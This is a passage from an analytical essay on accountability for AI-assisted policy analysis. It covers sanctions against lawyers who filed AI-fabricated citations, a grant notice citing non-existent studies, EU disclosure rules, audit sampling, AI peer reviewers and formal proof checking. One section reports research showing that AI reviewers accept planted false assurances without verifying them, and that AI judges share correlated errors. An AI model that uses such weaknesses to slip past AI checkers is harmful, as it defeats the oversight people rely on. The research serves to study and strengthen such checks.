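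This reply works well for the water bond, where the voters make the decision and nobody has to follow the association's advice. It is weaker for a regulation that binds people. Someone who challenges the arsenic limit can make the agency's toxicologists defend it, and the challenge has value because the toxicologists are able to do so. If officials have passed on a model's reasoning without examining it, nobody will be able to defend the rule. Danaher's conclusion is therefore too strong for AI-assisted decisions in general but seems right for binding decisions made this way.

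### Courts hold the signer responsible

On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that did not exist. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how the cases had got there, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the cases and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did so without determining where the cases came from or whether AI was involved.

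The Nebraska Supreme Court had taken this approach in March in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal. The husband's lawyer blamed his invented quotations on a cracked laptop screen and on filing the wrong draft, and he too denied using AI. The judges held that their analysis would be the same whether or not he had used it. A lawyer must not "knowingly" make a false statement of law to a court, and the judges agreed with other courts that failing to review a brief adequately and verify its law is enough to count as doing so knowingly.

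The husband's lawyer made 57 errors in the brief's 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). The wife's side found the errors and filed a motion with a chart of examples less than four weeks after the brief, because discrediting it would help them win.

Many of the errors were harder to spot than an invented case. The court's table lists 20 problematic authorities and classes only four as fictitious cases. Most of the others were real cases, statutes or court rules, but the brief attributed to them quotations or conclusions they did not contain. Someone had to read the original documents to discover this, and nobody has a comparable motive to check a taxpayers' association's leaflet this way.

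The court also penalized the client, striking out the husband's brief and dismissing his appeal, although "in fairness to Jason" it first checked the original judgment for plain error and found none. Like the voter who relies on the association, he had relied on an intermediary whose work he probably could not assess.

*ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that a New Mexico lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction had ChatGPT summarise the trial, then filed a brief containing testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. It punished him even though he clearly explained how the error happened. According to *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026), he told the justices that he had not compared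 the summary with the transcript.

US government lawyers also answer to an ethics office inside the Justice Department. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg Law's reporting, describes anonymous summaries of two cases that the office released on 17 November 2026. One lawyer had used AI to draft a court filing that contained invented quotations and had then misled the court about it. The office found that this lawyer had broken the rules "knowingly and intentionally". The other case concerned confidentiality, because the lawyer had uploaded documents to a public AI program in violation of a protective order. State bar authorities could discipline both lawyers.

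Bloomberg Law noted that the case of the invented quotations matches its earlier reporting on Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor in North Carolina, although the summary does not name him. The court looked beyond Renfer, who signed the brief, and ordered senior leaders of his office to explain why the office should not share responsibility, according to *Court Finds Federal Prosecutor Filed Brief Containing Fabricated Quotes* (2026). This was one way of dealing with the problem of many hands, since Renfer's supervisors also had to appear and answer questions.

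Renfer told the judge that he had taken on too much work at once, and he accepted full responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* reports that the judge repeatedly suggested his explanations "strained credulity", including his account of why his written explanation had not mentioned AI. His workload would not excuse misleading the court, though it might make him look like one of Elish's operators. The judge publicly reprimanded him in an 18-page order. Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* reports that the office had fired him after 17 years, but Bloomberg Government's headline says he quit.

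The error may also harm his colleagues. FindLaw points out that judges have long assumed federal prosecutors' citations are particularly reliable, and may scrutinise them more closely if that stops being true. A prosecutor who has always checked her citations would then lose some of the court's trust because of a colleague's filing.

### An agency that could not give its reasons

A court can penalise a lawyer for a false citation. If a federal agency relies on one, a court may be able to block the agency's decision, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires US agencies to act reasonably and explain their reasons. This requirement makes the Act one of the few American laws that directly enforce accountability for a policy.

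In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress had appropriated $101 million for the programme and reserved most of it for repeating projects that rigorous evaluation had proved effective. The department's notices required projects to promote "body literacy", which it defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Hennepin County in Minnesota, another county and two nonprofits sued.

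Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims. He called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations, but the use of AI is inferred from the pattern of errors, and the case has not established how the department produced the citations. The opinion also quotes a declaration from the plaintiffs' side that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two of the five seemed to be made up, and the other three resembled articles in different journals.

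Accounts of the ruling already overstate the judge's certainty. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that he found the department had built its policy on citations that do not exist. But it makes the good point that the fabrications appear exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. The department's own notice acknowledged a "near absence" of education standards for body literacy. Deloitte could offer to correct the citations after the errors in the Newfoundland health plan, but this department may have no sound studies to cite instead.

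At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften the policy by telling the judge that not all the programming had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought such qualifications might be sensible but gave them no weight, because they came from the lawyer, not the agency. Courts consider only the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision.

That rule is especially useful against pass-through. An official who never examined an AI analysis could have a model write a much better justification within minutes of learning about a lawsuit. The official could then sound answerable despite having had no reasons at the time of the decision. Under this rule, the new justification could not be used to uphold the decision.

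*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) bars the department from implementing the policy until a final ruling. Judge Cooper declined to order the return of grants that the department had already cancelled. He also found it likely that the policy's requirements were too vague, ran counter to the evidence and departed from earlier policy without acknowledging the change, so the department might well have lost even without the doubtful citations. The order protects the public from a badly explained decision, but it does not penalise any individual official, and the public still doesn't know who put the citations in the notices or whether anyone looked them up.

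### Two European rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or manipulated by AI. They do not have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and for a large company the limit is the higher of the two.

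The exemption makes sense if the reviewer is an evaluator. Once an editor has tested every claim in an article, labeling it as AI-drafted gives readers little useful information and might lead them to distrust good work. But the Act does not define how thorough the review must be. An editor who reads an AI analysis only for style and approves it could argue that she has reviewed it, and readers would see no label after either kind of review.

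The European Commission has been developing a voluntary code of practice to explain how publishers should comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked organisations that rely on the exemption to record who was responsible, how they organised the review and when they approved the text. This would give an investigator someone to question, but a name and a date do not prove that that person checked the analysis. Because the rule concerns text, a columnist who rewrites a model's argument entirely by hand may have nothing to label.

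Data protection law takes a different approach by putting the duty to explain on the organisation that knows how the result was produced. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method in broad terms, kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

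The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21), that calculating a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court worried that people would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the rejected applicant because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

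This closely resembles the problem with the association's analyst. The court recognised that a person can formally make a decision while its substance comes from a machine earlier in the chain. It then looked for an organisation that could explain that substance. In 2025, in a later case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that produced such a result, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

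A voter cannot use these rulings to question a model's developer about the water bond. The rulings protect individuals against automated decisions about themselves, based on their personal data, and an endorsement of a reservoir is not such a decision. The developer could also tell her less than SCHUFA could tell a borrower, because SCHUFA designed its scoring method for one purpose, while the developer of a general model has probably never considered reservoirs in that state.

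### Congress makes rules but rarely enforces them in public

Congress has rules on how its staff may use AI. In 2023 the House's administrators allowed staff to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, for research and evaluation, and told them not to enter sensitive data. The House adopted a broader AI policy in 2024. Yet nobody has been able to name a case in which either chamber enforced its AI rules against an office. Representative Luna, whose aide left the chatbot's label in an amendment summary, was unconcerned.

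Offices that give their members unchecked AI analysis may be following the rules. The early rules mostly protected data, so an aide could comply with every privacy setting and still pass on a bad summary of a public bill. Lawyers, by contrast, owe courts a duty of accuracy whatever tool they use.

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause also prevents courts from questioning members of Congress about their legislative acts, and the Supreme Court has extended this protection to aides who help with those acts. A judge therefore cannot require a senator to explain the analysis behind a vote, as a judge could require a health department to explain the studies behind a grant notice. There is good reason for this protection, since a president could otherwise use prosecutors and courts to intimidate legislators. It leaves the questioning mainly to members' colleagues, journalists and voters.

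In a committee meeting, on camera, colleagues can ask an amendment's sponsor what a clause means, and a sponsor who can't answer may lose votes. But members on the same side rarely want to embarrass each other, and members on the other side often oppose the amendment already. If both sides have read the same AI summary, neither may know what to ask.

### What can voters, members and readers do?

Members of the taxpayers' association can question the board, vote against it or leave, and an association that depends on annual dues has reason to fear losing members. But most members joined because they didn't want to study water bonds themselves. They are unlikely to ask how the analyst worked unless someone tells them there is a problem, and an undisclosed AI analysis gives them no sign of one.

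Voters can punish a party at an election, but each has only one vote with which to judge everything it has done. Someone who learns that her party's experts passed on a faulty analysis of the bond may still prefer the party to its rivals on taxes, schools and policing. The party knows this, so the threat is weak unless the error becomes a large scandal. Party leaders can dismiss a careless adviser more easily, though they may care more about whether the advice helped them win than whether it was accurate.

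Newspaper readers can complain, demand a correction or cancel their subscriptions. In Britain, newspapers that belong to the regulator IPSO must correct significant inaccuracies promptly, and IPSO can order them to publish a correction. The United States has no press regulator of this kind. A correction fixes only the statement it addresses. If a newspaper withdraws an AI-invented quotation from a story about the bond, readers still don't learn whether anyone checked the rest.

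The Nebraska judges were willing to treat a lawyer's failure to verify as knowing, but American libel law does not treat a publisher's failure the same way. A public official who sues a newspaper for a false statement has to prove that the newspaper knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not enough to prove this, and that the publisher must have had serious doubts. A publisher who trusted the AI completely may therefore have a better defence than one who suspected it was wrong.

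No official needs to be involved in the water bond, either. A false forecast of the river's flow doesn't defame anyone, so usually nobody could sue over it. The voters who relied on the forecast would share the loss through their taxes, but the association owes them no general legal duty to be right.

Stronger legal penalties could make voters worse off. If a losing campaign could sue every association whose forecast proved wrong, small associations would stop endorsing measures, and voters would lose a guide that has often helped them. Rich organisations would keep endorsing because they could afford lawyers. Members can demand an explanation without creating that danger, provided the association has one.

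### Have penalties reduced errors?

There is no good evidence that they have, though the rising number of cases does not prove that they haven't. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon noted there were enough such cases for a website devoted to recording them. The best-known database, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's, listed more than a thousand court decisions worldwide by the spring of 2026. A stricter tracker by Axis Intelligence listed only 48 incidents in early December, and the news service newswire.nz, in an article carried by Newsroom America, found that one of them, *State v. Smith*, does not meet the tracker's own requirement that a court establish the AI origin.

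Judges in more states are finding AI errors in court filings. *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (Buckley, 2026) reports that the court decided its first such cases in June 2026 and dismissed a petition in one of them. *Justices ask lawyer about ‘significant errors’ in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that justices in West Virginia questioned a lawyer in the autumn about "fabricated" material in a filing. These cases don't show how often lawyers make such errors.

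The number of filings caught with invented cases depends on how many filings lawyers write with AI and on how carefully other people read them. If AI-drafted filings quadruple in a year and courts catch twice as many with invented cases, the error rate has halved, provided the courts are equally good at catching them in both years. If opponents have also started running every citation through a database, the rate has fallen even further. Nobody has published the figures needed to work out how the rate has changed.

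The two Nebraska cases also don't show that the first penalty failed. The court decided *Prososki* in March and *Smith* in December, but lawyers could have written a brief in *Smith* before they heard about *Prososki*.

A penalty ought to change behaviour if the expected loss is larger than the cost of checking. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to verify a brief and her time is worth $300 an hour, so checking costs $900. A $5,000 fine alone would justify the check only if skipping it carried more than an 18 percent chance of being fined. But if an invented case could cost her $200,000 in lost work and reputation, a chance of less than half a percent would be enough. For most lawyers, the threat to their licence probably matters far more than the fine.

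By the same calculation, the association has little financial reason to check. If examining the bond analysis would take $1,500 of an analyst's time, and an exposed error would drive away fifty members who each pay $40 a year, the association stands to lose $2,000 in annual dues. Checking would pay only if the chance of exposure were at least 75 percent. Many boards care about giving members good advice and will check anyway, more for that reason than for fear of losing dues.

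People also have to know about a risk before a penalty can deter them. The New Mexico lawyer said he had not understood how much AI could make up. One of the justices asked whether he watched the news, since lawyers who relied on AI hallucinations were on it "every single day". His case suggests that publicity does not reach everyone, even in a profession with compulsory training and much to lose. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they were paid and given immediate feedback, so penalties may work better when people learn of their mistakes quickly. A lawyer may hear of a mistake from her opponent within weeks, but the analyst may not learn of one about the reservoir for decades.

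Even an effective penalty might reduce only the errors that lead to punishment. A lawyer who reads about these cases will probably start looking up every citation. But a judge is unlikely to sanction her if the AI leaves out her client's strongest argument, and her opponent has good reason not to point out the omission.

Penalties can also encourage people to hide how an error happened. Both Nebraska lawyers denied using AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases, among other violations. Courts punish such dishonesty severely to discourage it, but a lawyer who thinks nobody can prove where a citation came from may still deny using AI. If she is lying, the court can punish her for the false citation without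 ever learning which tool produced it or what else in the brief came from it.

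## What could put a check back into the chain?

An intermediary can easily catch invented sources and arithmetic errors, and AI reviewers now find many subtler mistakes for less than a dollar per document. Bad assumptions and missing arguments are harder to catch without a person who knows the subject. In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof that nobody has followed, but people still have to check that it proves the statement they meant to prove.

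### Checking parts of an analysis

The analyst at the taxpayers' association can't redo a thirty-year simulation of water demand before Friday, but she can look up every study the AI model cites. Anyone who had done this would have caught the invented articles in Newfoundland's health plan and South Africa's draft AI policy. She also has to read the relevant pages, because a real source may not support the claim it's cited for, as happened with most of the problem citations in the Nebraska divorce appeal.

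Rerunning the calculations takes little longer. She can recompute the repayments in a spreadsheet and compare the leaflet's figures with the memo's. But a spreadsheet can't show whether the numbers she typed into it, such as the river's flow, are right.

Checks like these mostly remove the kind of error that causes a scandal. To learn how often the analysis itself is wrong, an office has to redo some of it in full.

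### Auditing a random sample

An office can pick some of its finished analyses at random and have specialists redo them from the evidence up. Suppose 10 percent of the analyses are wrong and a full check always finds the error. Each analysis in the sample has a 0.9 chance of being sound, so the chance that 20 of them are all sound is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The probability that the audit finds at least one error is therefore

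1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Real specialists miss some errors, and if they catch only 60 percent, the chance that the audit finds one falls from 88 to 71 percent. Rare errors are harder to find. If only 1 percent of the analyses are wrong, an audit of 20 has an 18 percent chance of finding an error, even with specialists who miss nothing, and the office would need to audit about 210 to get back to 88 percent.

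A clean audit is weaker evidence than it looks, because an audit of 20 would still find no errors about one time in twenty if the office's error rate were 14 percent. An audit can also reveal a bad source without showing whether a particular claim is right. If the specialists find two errors in 20, voters have a reason to be wary of everything the office publishes. But the water bond analysis was probably not in the sample, so nobody would know any more about the river than before.

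Random selection can also miss a pattern. If all the errors are in prison policy, which makes up 5 percent of the office's work, a random sample of 20 analyses has a 36 percent chance of including none on prisons. Auditors can avoid this by drawing some analyses from each subject.

At the $1,500 per check assumed earlier, 20 audits would cost $30,000. That is too much for a small association, but several could share an auditor. The threat of an audit probably wouldn't change the association's behaviour by itself. If auditors examine one analysis in ten and exposure costs the association $2,000 in dues, skipping the check costs it $200 on average and saves $1,500. The main benefit of audits is showing which offices deserve trust, which hardly anyone knows now.

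### Forming a view before seeing the answer

An analyst can also write down her own view before she opens the AI model, which is one of the few defences against omissions that take little effort. She notes roughly what she expects the bond to cost, what could go wrong with the reservoir and whether she would endorse it. If the model's analysis then omits a drought she had listed, she is likely to notice.

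Experiments with people support the habit. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's bad advice when they had to decide before seeing it. The West Point cadets, who also answered first, fit this pattern. But the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial benefited from AI whether they answered before or after seeing its advice, so the order may matter less when the advice is good.

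The habit takes time, and it does little for an analyst who knows nothing about reservoirs. It may also make her cling to a wrong first answer, as some of the pathologists seem to have done when they rejected correct suggestions. She can reduce that danger by treating a disagreement as a reason to investigate. If the association publishes her first verdict beside the model's, voters also get the warning they lose when she only passes along the model's verdict.

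### Naming the person who checked

Some newsrooms already have a person oversee AI-assisted work. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers in the Netherlands, who described drafting guidelines, testing tools and supervising their use. Labels such as "edited by a journalist" are becoming more common, according to the paper. The interviews show how journalists want to work with AI, but they don't measure how many errors the supervision catches.

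A name gives readers someone to question, which restores some answerability. But it doesn't show whether that person tested the claims or only corrected the punctuation. A record of which claims she tested, how she tested them and what she rejected would be more useful. The board gains only someone to blame if the association doesn't give her time for this work.

The number of rejections is especially informative. Suppose one in ten of the model's analyses is wrong and the checker catches 60 percent of the errors. She would then have about a 0.2 percent chance of approving all of 100 analyses. If her log shows 100 approvals in a row, either the model is much better than the association thinks or she isn't really checking. Her editor can find out which by slipping a few known mistakes into the next batch.

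### Can AI check AI?

Researchers test AI reviewers in the same way. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues took 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had AI models insert 357 errors. These included misquoted sources, swapped digits, flipped signs and abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper. All the papers were newer than the reviewing models' training data. The best of the twelve AI reviewers caught 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning.

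| Type of error | Best reviewer's detection rate, astrophysics | Best reviewer's detection rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 60% |
| Numbers | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| General, such as internal contradictions | 82% | 84% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 61 percent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12 percent. Newer models have replaced all three, so an office running the test today would probably get better results.

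Tools helped when they gave the model an ability or information it lacked. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79 percent of the numerical errors in astrophysics when it only read the papers and 91 percent when it could also write and run code. Skepthical, a reviewer that the researchers built, always retrieves and reads the cited papers. It caught 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27 percent. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned the literature. Models are unlikely to have learned much about a county engineer's report on a reservoir, so an AI reviewer of the water bond should be given the report.

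#### What AI reviewers miss

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 at about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For one, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had left out unwelcome results, but none of the AI systems did.

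Omissions are a danger in policy analysis too, but the test has limits. The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to delete text to make the test hard. He didn't check all 100 errors by hand, and nobody knows whether planted errors resemble the ones real authors make.

The price also leaves out the time it takes to read the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in its best run, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on copies without planted errors and found rates below 10 percent for most systems. But some models raise few false alarms because they make few comments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a benchmark built on reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 94 percent of GPT-5.4's criticisms met the standard for a good one, but it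 found only 27 percent of the issues it was supposed to find. Gemini 3.0 Pro found 38 percent, but only 53 percent of its criticisms met the standard.

For the water bond, suppose an AI reviewer catches 70 percent of the first model's false approvals and wrongly rejects 10 percent of its correct approvals. The voter's probability that an endorsed bond is sound rises from 0.90 to 0.96, slightly more than with the better human checker in the earlier example. If the reviewer shares so many of the first model's blind spots that it catches only 20 percent of the false approvals, the probability rises to 0.91.

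#### Several AI reviewers may be worth only two

That makes it important to know how often AI models err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using a standard formula for *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

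effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more such judges could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Agreement was still informative, since the judges were right 90.9 percent of the time when all nine agreed, but independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together.

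People disagree about the answers to some of the questions, and several of the models are now old, so the exact number won't carry over to policy analysis. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other AI judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two versions of a model that differed only in the random seed used in training had more closely correlated errors than different models did. An association that has to use AI to check AI should therefore at least choose a reviewer from another developer.

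Litvak's pooled result seems to contradict this, since adding systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But he counted an error as caught if any one system flagged it, while Kohli's judges had to outvote each other. Pooling is useful for listing suspicious passages, but it also collects every system's false alarms, so somebody has to check the list.

A human expert may notice different things than an AI does. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers. AI review therefore seems to work better as an addition to an expert than as a replacement for one.

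#### AI reviewers also defer

AI reviewers can show something like automation bias. Liu and Gao asked eleven AI model configurations to look for security flaws in computer code, and gave them notes from an automatic analysis tool. Some of the notes were wrong, either listing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or listing an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models' answers suggest why. A model usually looked for and found a check it was told was missing, but when told the check was there, it often repeated this as fact without looking. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80 percent of false alarms but only 28 percent of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted both kinds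 about equally often, so it was mostly able to verify the assurances but hadn't done so.

Telling the models to treat the notes as unverified worked well on one set of code, but the effect did not replicate on another. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose from 54 to 66 percent when it verified each claim in a separate step and was then shown which claims had failed. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Making the model decide before it saw the notes, as people are sometimes asked to do, helped it use true notes but did little against false assurances.

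This suggests that the association should leave reassurances out of what it gives an AI reviewer. A memo that begins "staff have verified the cost figures" may lead the reviewer to skip them. It would be safer to submit each claim separately, with the document that is supposed to support it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof comes closest to a check that needs no human to follow the argument. A mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then makes a fully independent check, accepting the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

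In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof had a Lean version that computers could check. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that it also came with 1,147 pages, which were still unpublished when the reviewing committee hoped to release the Lean version.

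The committee's five outside experts did not need to confirm every line of the argument. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described the experts' task in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* as checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

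The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its result was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that proof checkers are not designed to detect.

The same mistake is easy to make with the water bond. Suppose the board wants to know whether water charges will cover the repayments, and a model proves that total charges over 30 years exceed total repayments. The charges bring in $4 million a year for the first ten years and $8 million a year for the next twenty, or $200 million in all. Repayments total about $173 million, so the theorem is true. But repayments are almost $5.8 million every year, so the charges fall short by about $1.8 million a year for the first decade.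 The proof is valid, but it covers only the total, and the board meant to ask about every year.

Announcements can widen that gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's published proof about the equations of fluid flow, which also had a Lean version, was narrower than its announcement had suggested. A reader who knew only that a computer had verified "the proof" could easily have believed the broader claim.

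Even so, a machine check saves experts a lot of work. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), a test of AI systems on unpublished mathematics, used roughly 30 expert referees to grade five systems' answers to ten problems. The human solutions to those problems were at most 12 pages each. Checking a proof of more than a thousand pages by hand would take far longer, but with a machine check, the Yang–Mills committee could concentrate on definitions and statements.

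#### How much of a policy analysis could a computer verify?

A computer could check some parts of policy analysis. It could verify that a repayment schedule follows from the loan's terms, that a budget adds up, or that a benefits formula never leaves anyone worse off for earning an extra dollar. It could also test a bill's definitions against a list of cases. For the draft bill that defined "state" as the 50 states, testing the case of a Washington, DC, resident would have shown that the resident didn't qualify. But somebody has to translate the bill into formal rules and think to test that case.

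A computer can't prove how much water the river will carry in 2045, how fast the county will grow or whether builders will keep to their estimate. Those are predictions, and only evidence can support them. A computer also can't settle whether cheaper water for farmers is worth higher taxes for homeowners.

The most useful result a model could produce would probably be a proof that the bond's benefits exceed its costs if the river carries at least a certain flow, construction costs no more than a certain sum, and the state gives certain weights to different groups. Nobody would then need to check the steps between the assumptions and the verdict, so the analyst could spend her time checking the river's flow and the members could debate the weights.

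### "AI was used" or "this is what we checked"?

A check helps voters more if they know about it. The simplest disclosure is a note that AI was used, but voters can't tell from it whether the analyst verified every figure or copied them all. A longer statement on the association's leaflet could read: "An AI model drafted this analysis. Our analyst recalculated the repayments and read the six studies it cites. Nobody tested the forecast of the river's flow." Voters who read this would know which claims rest on the model alone.

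The longer statement also makes penalties for lying more useful. If the analyst writes that she read six studies when she didn't, she has lied, and a member can expose the lie by asking her what is in them.

#### How readers react

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in news. Their 34 participants read short political and lifestyle articles, first without a label and then with either a one-line or a detailed note about AI. The detailed note described what the AI had done, said a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source.

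One-line notes left trust about the same. With detailed notes, trust in lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2 points out of 15, while trust in political articles hardly changed. Half the participants said they would subscribe to the outlet when there was no label, compared with 44 percent when there were one-line notes and 28 percent when there were detailed ones. This overall fall was just short of statistical significance, but the fall for articles written largely by AI was significant.

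Participants also looked at sources more often when articles had labels. They spent a token on 31 percent of articles without a label, 42 percent with a one-line note and 46 percent with a detailed note. This is encouraging, but most participants gave interest in the topic as a reason for looking, and a token revealed only the source's name and headline. The experiment was also small, its participants came from around one research institute, and the session without labels always came first.

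About two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed notes, even though these lowered some measures of trust. A later paper, *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026), argues that neither format gives readers what they need and supports short notes that they can open for more detail. That would suit the association, which could print one line on its leaflet and put the full record of its checks online.

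The experiment's detailed note stated that a human had approved the article but did not list any claims that person had checked, so the experiment did not test whether such a list would help. Other research suggests that it could. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) cites a study in which labels reading "AI-generated" made people believe headlines less because they assumed no human had been involved. Prajod and colleagues cite another in which readers trusted AI-labelled articles less, but the drop in trust was smaller when the articles listed their sources.

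If nobody has checked an analysis, a label that makes readers more cautious is useful. But a general label also reduces trust in careful work.

#### Honest intermediaries may pay for it

Readers start with little trust in AI. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 found that 20 percent of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37 percent who trust most news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Trust in chatbot news was 44 percent among people who use chatbots for news and 17 percent among those who don't. Press Gazette put overall trust in chatbot answers in the UK at 6 percent. These figures are about chatbots, not newspapers that use AI, but they suggest how some readers will react to an AI label.

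Users' trust doesn't seem to depend on checking. Only 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 percent for search engines, partly because fewer people use chatbots for news. Among those who click through, 44 percent do so to verify facts, so a link to the evidence is useful to at least some readers.

An intermediary that discloses AI use may therefore lose followers to one that uses it just as much but doesn't say so. This may be one reason so few disclose. The Athens daily newspaper journalists' union has had an AI code of ethics since 2025, yet the Digital News Report found that disclosure in Greek journalism "remains the exception", according to iMEdD Lab. A legal duty such as Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act can reduce the disadvantage, but only if regulators can identify the organisations that fail to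 disclose.

People can also drop a label when they repeat a claim. If each person who repeats the association's endorsement has an 80 percent chance of including the note about the river, the note will remain after three repetitions only about half the time. The quotation in the *Calexico Chronicle* that a detector classed as AI-generated apparently reached the reporter with no label. The association can make the warning harder to lose by putting it in the endorsement itself, as in "worth its cost if the river keeps its present flow". A reporter could still cut the condition, but only by changing the claim.
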